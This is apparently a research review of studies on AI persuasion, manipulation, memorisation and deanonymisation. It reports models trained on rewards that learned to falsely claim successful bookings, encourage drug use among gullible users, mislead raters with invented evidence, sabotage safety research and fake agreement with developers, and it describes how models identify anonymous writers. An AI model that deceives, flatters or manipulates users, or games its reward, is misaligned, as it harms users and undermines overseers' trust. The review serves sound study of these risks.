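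Realistic reward training can produce similar behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarises a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues let models earn rewards on coding tasks by exploiting loopholes. The models went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims. Standard safety training left up to 70 percent of the misbehaviour in place. Adding a single line that described the cheating as acceptable reduced its spread to other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the cheating itself was the same. Presumably, a model that has permission to cheat is less likely to learn to act like a cheater in other situations.

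Kutasov and colleagues used the reverse method. They put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and this reduced misbehaviour more than the good transcripts alone did.

These results show that Anthropic's second explanation for the blackmail in its tests, a side effect of training for other skills, is possible. They also suggest that a developer could make a model manipulative without training it on anything to do with persuasion, though the evidence for this is still limited. The closest evidence is the "evil" persona training in *Emergent Persuasion*, but training a model on a persona teaches it something much broader than training it on insecure code. Adding good examples in pretraining may not help, since Tice and colleagues found that it did not prevent this kind of spread.

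### Learning from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, for thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to falsely report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip by casting doubt on the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted to take drugs or commit violence and liked a chatbot that encouraged them, and the model learned to encourage them.

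Most real people presumably wouldn't reward that, so the researchers reran the second setting with only 2 percent of users giving such ratings. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and gave nearly everyone else sound advice. It did much the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The formula in the previous section helps explain this. It applies separately to each conversation, so a harmful reply can become common with one kind of user and stay rare with the rest.

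This makes the behaviour hard to detect. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved some test scores but reduced the harm only slightly. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings but not the subtler tactic of discouraging the trip. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

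The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems, and they wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users reward bad behaviour, but it can't show how many real users do.

### Misleading the raters

Paid raters should be harder to manipulate than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models on paid raters, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely improved the answers but made raters approve more of them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task, from 47 to 70 percent in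 another, and from 30 to 48 percent for programs. After training, the model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple checks raters ran.

For a while, people widely cited this as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then examined the code and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could not check whether an answer was right.

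They repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The first result was therefore fragile for reasons beyond the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain a model on the programming task, where the cuts were less severe.

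Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that training software often cuts long inputs short and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point has some force. The critique doesn't change the finding that real people accepted more wrong answers, but it does narrow what the experiment shows. The model learned to make its answers look right when it could not answer correctly and its judge could not tell the difference. Those conditions may resemble questions that are too hard for both the model and the rater. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a truthful answer usually earns some reward.

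The critics do not doubt the broader danger either. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users, and the ICLR post accepts that rewarding models for users' approval has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

### Competing for customers and votes

Businesses have a reason to train models to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between them, and the model trained on the winning message. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and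 after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

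Most of the problems increased, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch promoted a watch case's soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. But the increases look larger in the paper's summary than in its table. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation given in the summary is for Qwen, whose share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

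The summary also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the larger gain in sales raised Llama's false claims by only 5.7 percent. With Qwen, that method increased false claims by more than half and sales hardly at all. This doesn't fit well with the idea that higher sales require more deception. Some of the increase in deception may come from the extra training itself, and training a model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much.

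### Persuasion as the reward

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a model for persuasion alone. They used Bayesian persuasion, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of how much someone can gain by controlling what another person learns.

Suppose a grocer has 100 melons, of which 20 are ripe, and customers buy a melon only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be ripe. If the grocer reveals nothing, every melon is 20 percent likely to be ripe and he sells none. If he reveals which melons are ripe, he sells those 20. But if he announces that he will put a sticker on all 20 ripe melons and on 20 unripe ones, a melon with a sticker is 50 percent likely to be ripe, so he sells 40. Half the melons customers buy are unripe, even though they know his policy and reason perfectly. The only constraint is that the probabilities customers assign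 must average out to the true share of ripe melons. Here, 40 percent of melons have a 50 percent chance of being ripe and 60 percent have no chance, which averages to 20 percent.

In the experiment, one language model argued for a claim and another played the listener. Training rewarded the persuader for how far it moved the listener's final position in its favour, compared with the position the listener would have taken anyway. After this training, even a model with 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to listeners built on other models.

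Cheng and You describe the result as the strategic release of information rather than deception. However, the reward depended only on the listener's position, not on whether the claim was true, so it did not directly favour honest arguments. The theory also assumes that the listener knows the persuader's policy. Someone reading a chatbot's argument normally doesn't, so a tactic that is open in the theory could influence them without their knowledge.

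### Simulated people and real ones

Apart from the story and programming tasks with human raters, these reward experiments measured their main effects on simulated people. A persuader trained against a simulated customer, which is also a language model, may learn that model's quirks. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. This suggests that the sales skill transfers to people, but it doesn't show that false claims won them over. Cheng and You asked 45 people whether the simulated listener's changes of mind were reasonable, which doesn't show whether the same arguments would persuade those people.

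In experiments covered below, other kinds of post-training have made models more persuasive to real people. No controlled experiment has yet trained a model on real users' approval and measured the harm to them. Williams and colleagues considered running one, but it would have been costly, and in their settings it would have meant letting a model encourage real people to take drugs.

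## What models remember and infer about a particular person

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to treat gullible users differently, helped by a short description of each user. Real people don't come with a description, but a chatbot could still get information about them in three ways. It may have memorised details about a person in pretraining. The software around it may supply notes from earlier chats or a shop's customer record. Or it may infer something from what the person writes. Deleting a saved note doesn't remove what the model learned in training or prevent it from making inferences.

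### Details memorised in training

A model can't predict the digits of someone's phone number from general patterns. If the number often follows their name in the training text, the model can reduce its prediction error on those digits only by memorizing them. It later produces the number when a conversation resembles the text that came before the number in training, not by looking it up in a file on that person.

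*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test for memorisation. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count the passage as memorised if the model produces the other 50 exactly. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more. Models also reproduce more when a passage is repeated in the training text or when the prompt includes more of it. Nasr and colleagues later recovered gigabytes of training text from various models. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a study that reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. But models memorise only some of their training text, and most people's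 home addresses appear on far fewer web pages than a famous novel does, so models are probably less likely to memorise them.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, a small and now old model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of its training text. The researchers had to check each address because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. A con artist relying on a model's memory would have the same trouble telling real details from invented ones.

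In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), GPT-4o was more than 70 percent accurate on gender, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour when given only a first and last name, according to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think*. A first name usually indicates gender and most people are straight, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers note that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which suggests that the model associates traits with particular names. But a Scandinavian surname is also a clue to blue eyes, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

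### Recognising a writer from one text

Models can combine what they remember with what they infer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. One set of texts was 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviewers' identities, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time.

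To identify who wrote a text, a model needs to have seen the person's other writing. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of none of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. The researchers also ran Fable 5.2 five times on a set of Reddit comments. It gave the correct username in all five runs for 93 percent of comments by the users it labeled most familiar, and for 0.4 percent of comments by users it labeled unfamiliar. Style was only part of the evidence. In one review for a scientific journal, the clues to the reviewer's identity were his description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view on economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax.

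Across all the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right 31 percent of the time, so most comments remained anonymous. But on the public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 percent or more, so somebody looking for targets could ignore its less confident answers.

People who have published little may still be exposed to an agent that can search the web. The agent in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) turns a user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts, then searches for a matching person. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers tested the agent on profiles whose owners had used their real identities, after removing the identifying details. Someone who is trying to hide might leave fewer clues than these users did.

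It can be hard to tell whether a model has inferred something or read it. In an early run, Desai and colleagues asked a coding tool to name the author of a text that the tool's account holder had written. The tool quoted the account holder's email address, which it had already been given. They ran most later tests through a channel that didn't give the model account details.

### Drawing facts out of a conversation

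A model can infer private facts about someone whose writing was not in its training data. If a user mentions night shifts, a sore back and the price of scrubs, a model trained on many nurses' posts will probably guess that she is a nurse. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that such guesses can also accumulate over repeated chats.

In conversation, a model can also choose its next question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied this with a guessing game in which a questioner tries to work out a hidden personal fact. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists models' ability to make such inferences among the findings of AISI's research on influence. The game tests a skill that matters for manipulation, but it doesn't test whether a model can use the fact against the person.

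A chatbot can often get people to reveal personal information directly. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied chatbots designed to extract private details. Users revealed up to 12.5 times more personal information to them, according to infoDOCKET's *Report AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), though this was the largest effect, not the typical one. The designers used known prompting techniques and psychological tools, and adapting a model this way takes little programming knowledge.

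### What saved memory changes

A chatbot usually remembers last week's conversation because software saved some facts from it or wrote a summary. In the next chat, the software gives the model this text along with the user's new message. This does not change the model's internal numbers.

The notes can affect answers that should be the same for everyone. Suppose a user's saved notes record that she distrusts vaccines, and she asks whether a particular vaccine works. If the model softens its answer to suit her, *PersistBench* (2026) would call this memory-induced sycophancy, which means the notes led the model to tell her what she wants to hear.

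*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree more when given a saved profile of the user. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it built the profiles poorly. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models replied more deferentially when the researchers turned on memory. But the prompt used with memory also asked the model to act as the user's friend and make its replies personal and engaging, which may explain some of the change.

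Memory's effect on sycophancy depends on what the memory contains. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems on conversations in which the user had held a mistaken belief. With one system, Zep, later replies to moral questions were sycophantic 24.8 percent of the time if the assistant had supported the mistake, and 15.7 percent if it had pushed back. On science questions, the rates were 8.5 and 3.6 percent. When the user admitted the mistake, sycophancy dropped sharply in every system tested.

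Those studies measured what models wrote, while *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), measured effects on people. In the study, 992 participants discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a long survey, and a third's had no information about the participant. People in the first two groups felt that the chatbot knew them. But compared with the third group, they felt no closer to it, didn't report sharing more, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it.

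The researchers found a few differences in exploratory analyses, which they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The group with saved memory accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. Their messages also contained slightly more personal information, an average of 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, although that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. The chatbot had nothing to remember about the memory group yet, so its memory can't explain their reluctance, but its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

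This is reassuring about using a chatbot designed to help for five days. We can infer less from it about a companion chatbot that someone has talked to for a year, or about one designed to sell something.

### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the tailored messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

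*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the other well-known positive result. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81.2 percent higher odds of getting greater agreement after the debate than a human opponent who didn't have them. Without them, its odds were 21.9 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human debaters who got the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

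Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts shows what tailoring adds. The odds were about 49 percent higher with them (1.812/1.219). The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase. With only 150 debates in each of these two groups, the study can't distinguish a large benefit from none. GPT-4 with personal facts still beat the human debaters, but the study doesn't prove that the personal facts were the reason.

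Other studies found little or no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts gave a language model ten demographic facts about each participant and found that its tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues note that tailoring had only a small effect in the largest study of political conversations with AI. That study, which the next section covers, had about 77,000 participants.

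### Why the studies disagree

"Tailoring" and "persuasive" mean different things in these studies. For example, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) compared each participant's openness to new experiences with an openness score for each of ten real political adverts. Participants found the adverts more persuasive when the two matched, but this part of the study didn't test whether anyone's politics changed.

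| Study | What the tailoring used | What the researchers measured | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Perceived persuasiveness; willingness to pay or donate | Positive |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Perceived persuasiveness | Positive |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Change in agreement after a debate | Positive but uncertain |
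| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ten demographic facts | Change in attitude | None found |

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a published letter that demographic facts were too crude, and that the model in the Hackenburg and Margetts experiment had hardly tailored its messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that there was little tailoring. The null result therefore shows that giving a model demographic facts doesn't guarantee a better message, but it leaves open whether a message closely fitted to the reader would work. They reject the objection that demographic facts are too crude, because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political views and are the facts campaigns actually have.

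This last argument may be losing force. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that Teeny sees chat histories as a new source of the private details that demographic records lack. To show why such details matter, Teeny gives the example of a science-fiction fan who gets an advert for a fantasy film but can't stand dragons. A company that runs a chatbot with saved memory could know that the fan dislikes dragons.

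The outcome a study measures also matters, because people can rate a message as convincing and then not act on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. The two clearest positive results in the table rely at least partly on ratings of the message.

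Studies can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring by comparing a well-matched message with a badly matched one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less money than generic appeals, while correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Comparing good matches with bad ones would therefore have shown an effect in both studies. The matching score that Simchon and colleagues used may have this problem, since it runs from close matches to poor ones.

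On political questions, knowing a few demographic facts about someone probably does little to make a good argument more persuasive. Psychological detail may help more, but there is less evidence that it changes what people do. Few researchers had tested this by late 2025, when *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised the model's messages.

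Long-term memory might make tailoring more effective, but the 2026 research hasn't yet shown this. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasion system that stores a persona's history over simulated years and draws on a library of past experience. It beat another memory system in 51 of 75 comparisons of how well the dialogue advanced its goal. These comparisons measured dialogue quality, not whether real customers renewed their contracts.

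### Why fraud may be different

Tailoring political messages helps only if different groups respond differently to the same argument, and researchers dispute whether they do. A good argument about school uniforms may work about equally well on a nurse and a plumber, which would explain why knowing the listener's occupation helps so little.

A fraudster can use personal facts to find people who have savings or have just lost a husband, and to make a false story believable. A message about a suspicious payment is much more alarming if it names the right bank and a shop where the victim bought something yesterday. The political experiments don't measure either use, because no participant had to be convinced that a stranger was their bank. An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to fraud, because a criminal who writes to 10,000 people can profit if a handful of them pay.

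Of the studies above, the one by Zhan and colleagues comes closest to fraud, but it measured what people disclosed rather than what they lost. A later section covers romance-scam experiments, which test whether a model can win a target's trust. The donation appeals suggest that wrong details could also make a scam less effective, if people distrust a message that seems meant for someone else. It would then be risky for a scammer to use details that a model only partly remembers from training. A victim's saved chats would be far more useful, if the scammer could get them.

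## Experiments on whether AI can change people's views and actions

A few minutes of conversation with a language model can change people's political opinions, even when the model has no information about those people. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to argue for a position and paid people to talk to it. Because the model was told to argue, these experiments measure how well a model can change people's opinions, not how likely it is to try without being told to.

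### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most of the experiments follow the same steps. A participant reads a political statement and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns her to a treatment group, where a model argues for the statement, or a control group, where she might chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards she rates her agreement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings.

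Researchers need the control group because people often answer the same question a little differently the second time. Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 62 among people who heard the argument and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The effect of the argument is then 10 points rather than 12. Because researchers assign people to the groups at random, nothing else should differ systematically between them.

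An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Percentage points translate directly into numbers of people only when the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone signed a petition.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The published version reports 42,357 participants, many of whom took part more than once. Most accounts say there were nearly 77,000 participants, but that is the number of responses.

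The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed people's views more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The UK study was much larger, so it could detect a difference of about three points that a smaller study might miss.

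Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make the models more persuasive with further training. They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment so the models would imitate them, but this made no detectable difference. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest.

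The feedback method made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The effect of Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, making this small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. Commercial models gained much less, 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that it made little difference which one the reward model picked.

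This fits the earlier argument that rewards can take a model further than copying can. But the reward model only picked among replies that the language model could already write, so the experiment probably understates what full reward training could do.

Model size mattered less. A model pretrained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o from seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believed they were the same size. The difference was apparently due to changes in OpenAI's post-training, but the researchers couldn't see what those changes were. A developer may therefore make a model more persuasive while working on something else.

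The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, or 27 percent more. None of the other six strategies did as well. Two did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

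### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why some conversations persuaded more than others, the researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable factual claims in them. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that had their developers' own post-training.

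An automated check rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. As the table shows, the share was lower when the most persuasive models were given the instruction that made them most persuasive.

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, "use facts" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

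Other changes that increased persuasion also made models less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than its predecessor. Imitation training, which hadn't made models more persuasive, improved their accuracy by 4.9 points. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation.

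Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, so the data don't support the conclusion that lies persuade better than truth. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to include more and more facts may run out of reliable ones, which would make the falsehoods a by-product of that effort.

The researchers also told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test of lying, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

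### Voters and candidates

People may be easier to persuade about an obscure policy than about a presidential election. Lin and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Vargiu and Nai describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (*Nature*, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to what each person cared about.

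The conversations moved support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was above 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The difference may be because most Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and little about psychedelics policy. The model moved people more when they initially opposed its candidate and when it discussed policies instead of personalities. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

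They also examined 27 rhetorical strategies that the models used. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. Some of the supposed facts were wrong here too. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, despite their instructions. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in the information the models learned. If they are right, a gap in a model's training text can affect which voters it misinforms.

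### Models compared with adverts

Vargiu and Nai say that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Even the effect on the presidential race looks large by comparison, but the advertising figure comes from different people at different times, often during a real campaign.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared a campaign-style video with AI conversations in a single experiment. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the subject with one of four models. Compared with a control group, the video won over about 14 people in every 100 and the conversations about 20.

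The researchers had planned the same comparison for an argument against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. Using an estimate from an earlier study, they put the video's effect at about 6 people in 100, compared with about 14 in 100 for the models. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the model, far more than fits into a one-minute video, so some of the advantage may come from the extra time and content. A campaign would still have that advantage if it could get people to talk to its chatbot.

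Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The instruction to use facts, copied exactly from Hackenburg and colleagues, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so. In the first experiment, it cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 people in 100 to 13. Telling a model to use facts therefore doesn't always make it more persuasive, and a safeguard that only looked for dense factual argument would miss some persuasive conversations.

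### Models compared with skilled people

Early studies found little evidence that models could persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was negligible (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied so much between studies that the average isn't very informative. Seven of the 12 comparisons used one-off written messages rather than conversations, and most involved versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

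*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much harder test, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first three of the four experiments covered ten UK policy issues. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants towards its side, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the models moved them.

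| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Prolific is a website that pays people to take part in research. The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. The best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, across the first two experiments, no person was estimated to be as persuasive as the models were on average. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

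The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could argue with the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, check how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more factual claims. Their effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and the models were still 4.1 points ahead.

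The models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive once the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had taken around a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models had produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the number of factual claims in the models' conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

So a system that learned to argue from human text can persuade better than expert humans, though apparently because it says more, not because each sentence is better. The comparison also put the humans at a slight disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a campaign worker at a desk could. Still, a model that matches champion debaters when limited to their pace is a formidable persuader, and nobody outside an experiment has a reason to impose that limit.

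### Getting people to act

People can change their opinion without acting on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation running the petition.

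Talking to a model about the petition raised the rate of signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment. In the second, it raised the rate by 19.7 points compared with a neutral chat. The effects on donations were smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight strategies. In both, a condition's effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with its effect on signing (0.05 and 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation.

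However, other results support the same conclusion. How much participants said they had learned strongly predicted which conditions changed opinions, but not which increased signing. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for signatures, although it still added 16.2 points.

One reason may be that different people were responding. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it. Someone who has long favoured nuclear disarmament needs a reason to fill in a form today rather than another fact about warheads.

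The strategies aimed at action included stirring emotion, getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, moving from small commitments to larger ones, and asking people to imagine regretting not acting. A model told to combine all the strategies did best, adding 23.7 points. But the gap between the best strategy and the worst was only 7.5 points, so getting someone into a conversation at all seems to have mattered more than the technique.

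In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, which uses information differently from arguing about an issue. The canvassers were typing to strangers and might have done better on a doorstep.

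### Whether persuasion by information is manipulation

The models in the opinion experiments mostly tried to give facts and reasons, which El-Sayed and colleagues would call rational persuasion. Appeals to emotion or personal values worked less well. Participants in the contest with experts rated the unrestricted models higher than the slowed-down version for making strong arguments and for teaching them something. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Someone who changes their mind about a ballot measure because they learned a dozen true and relevant things about it seems to have little reason to complain.

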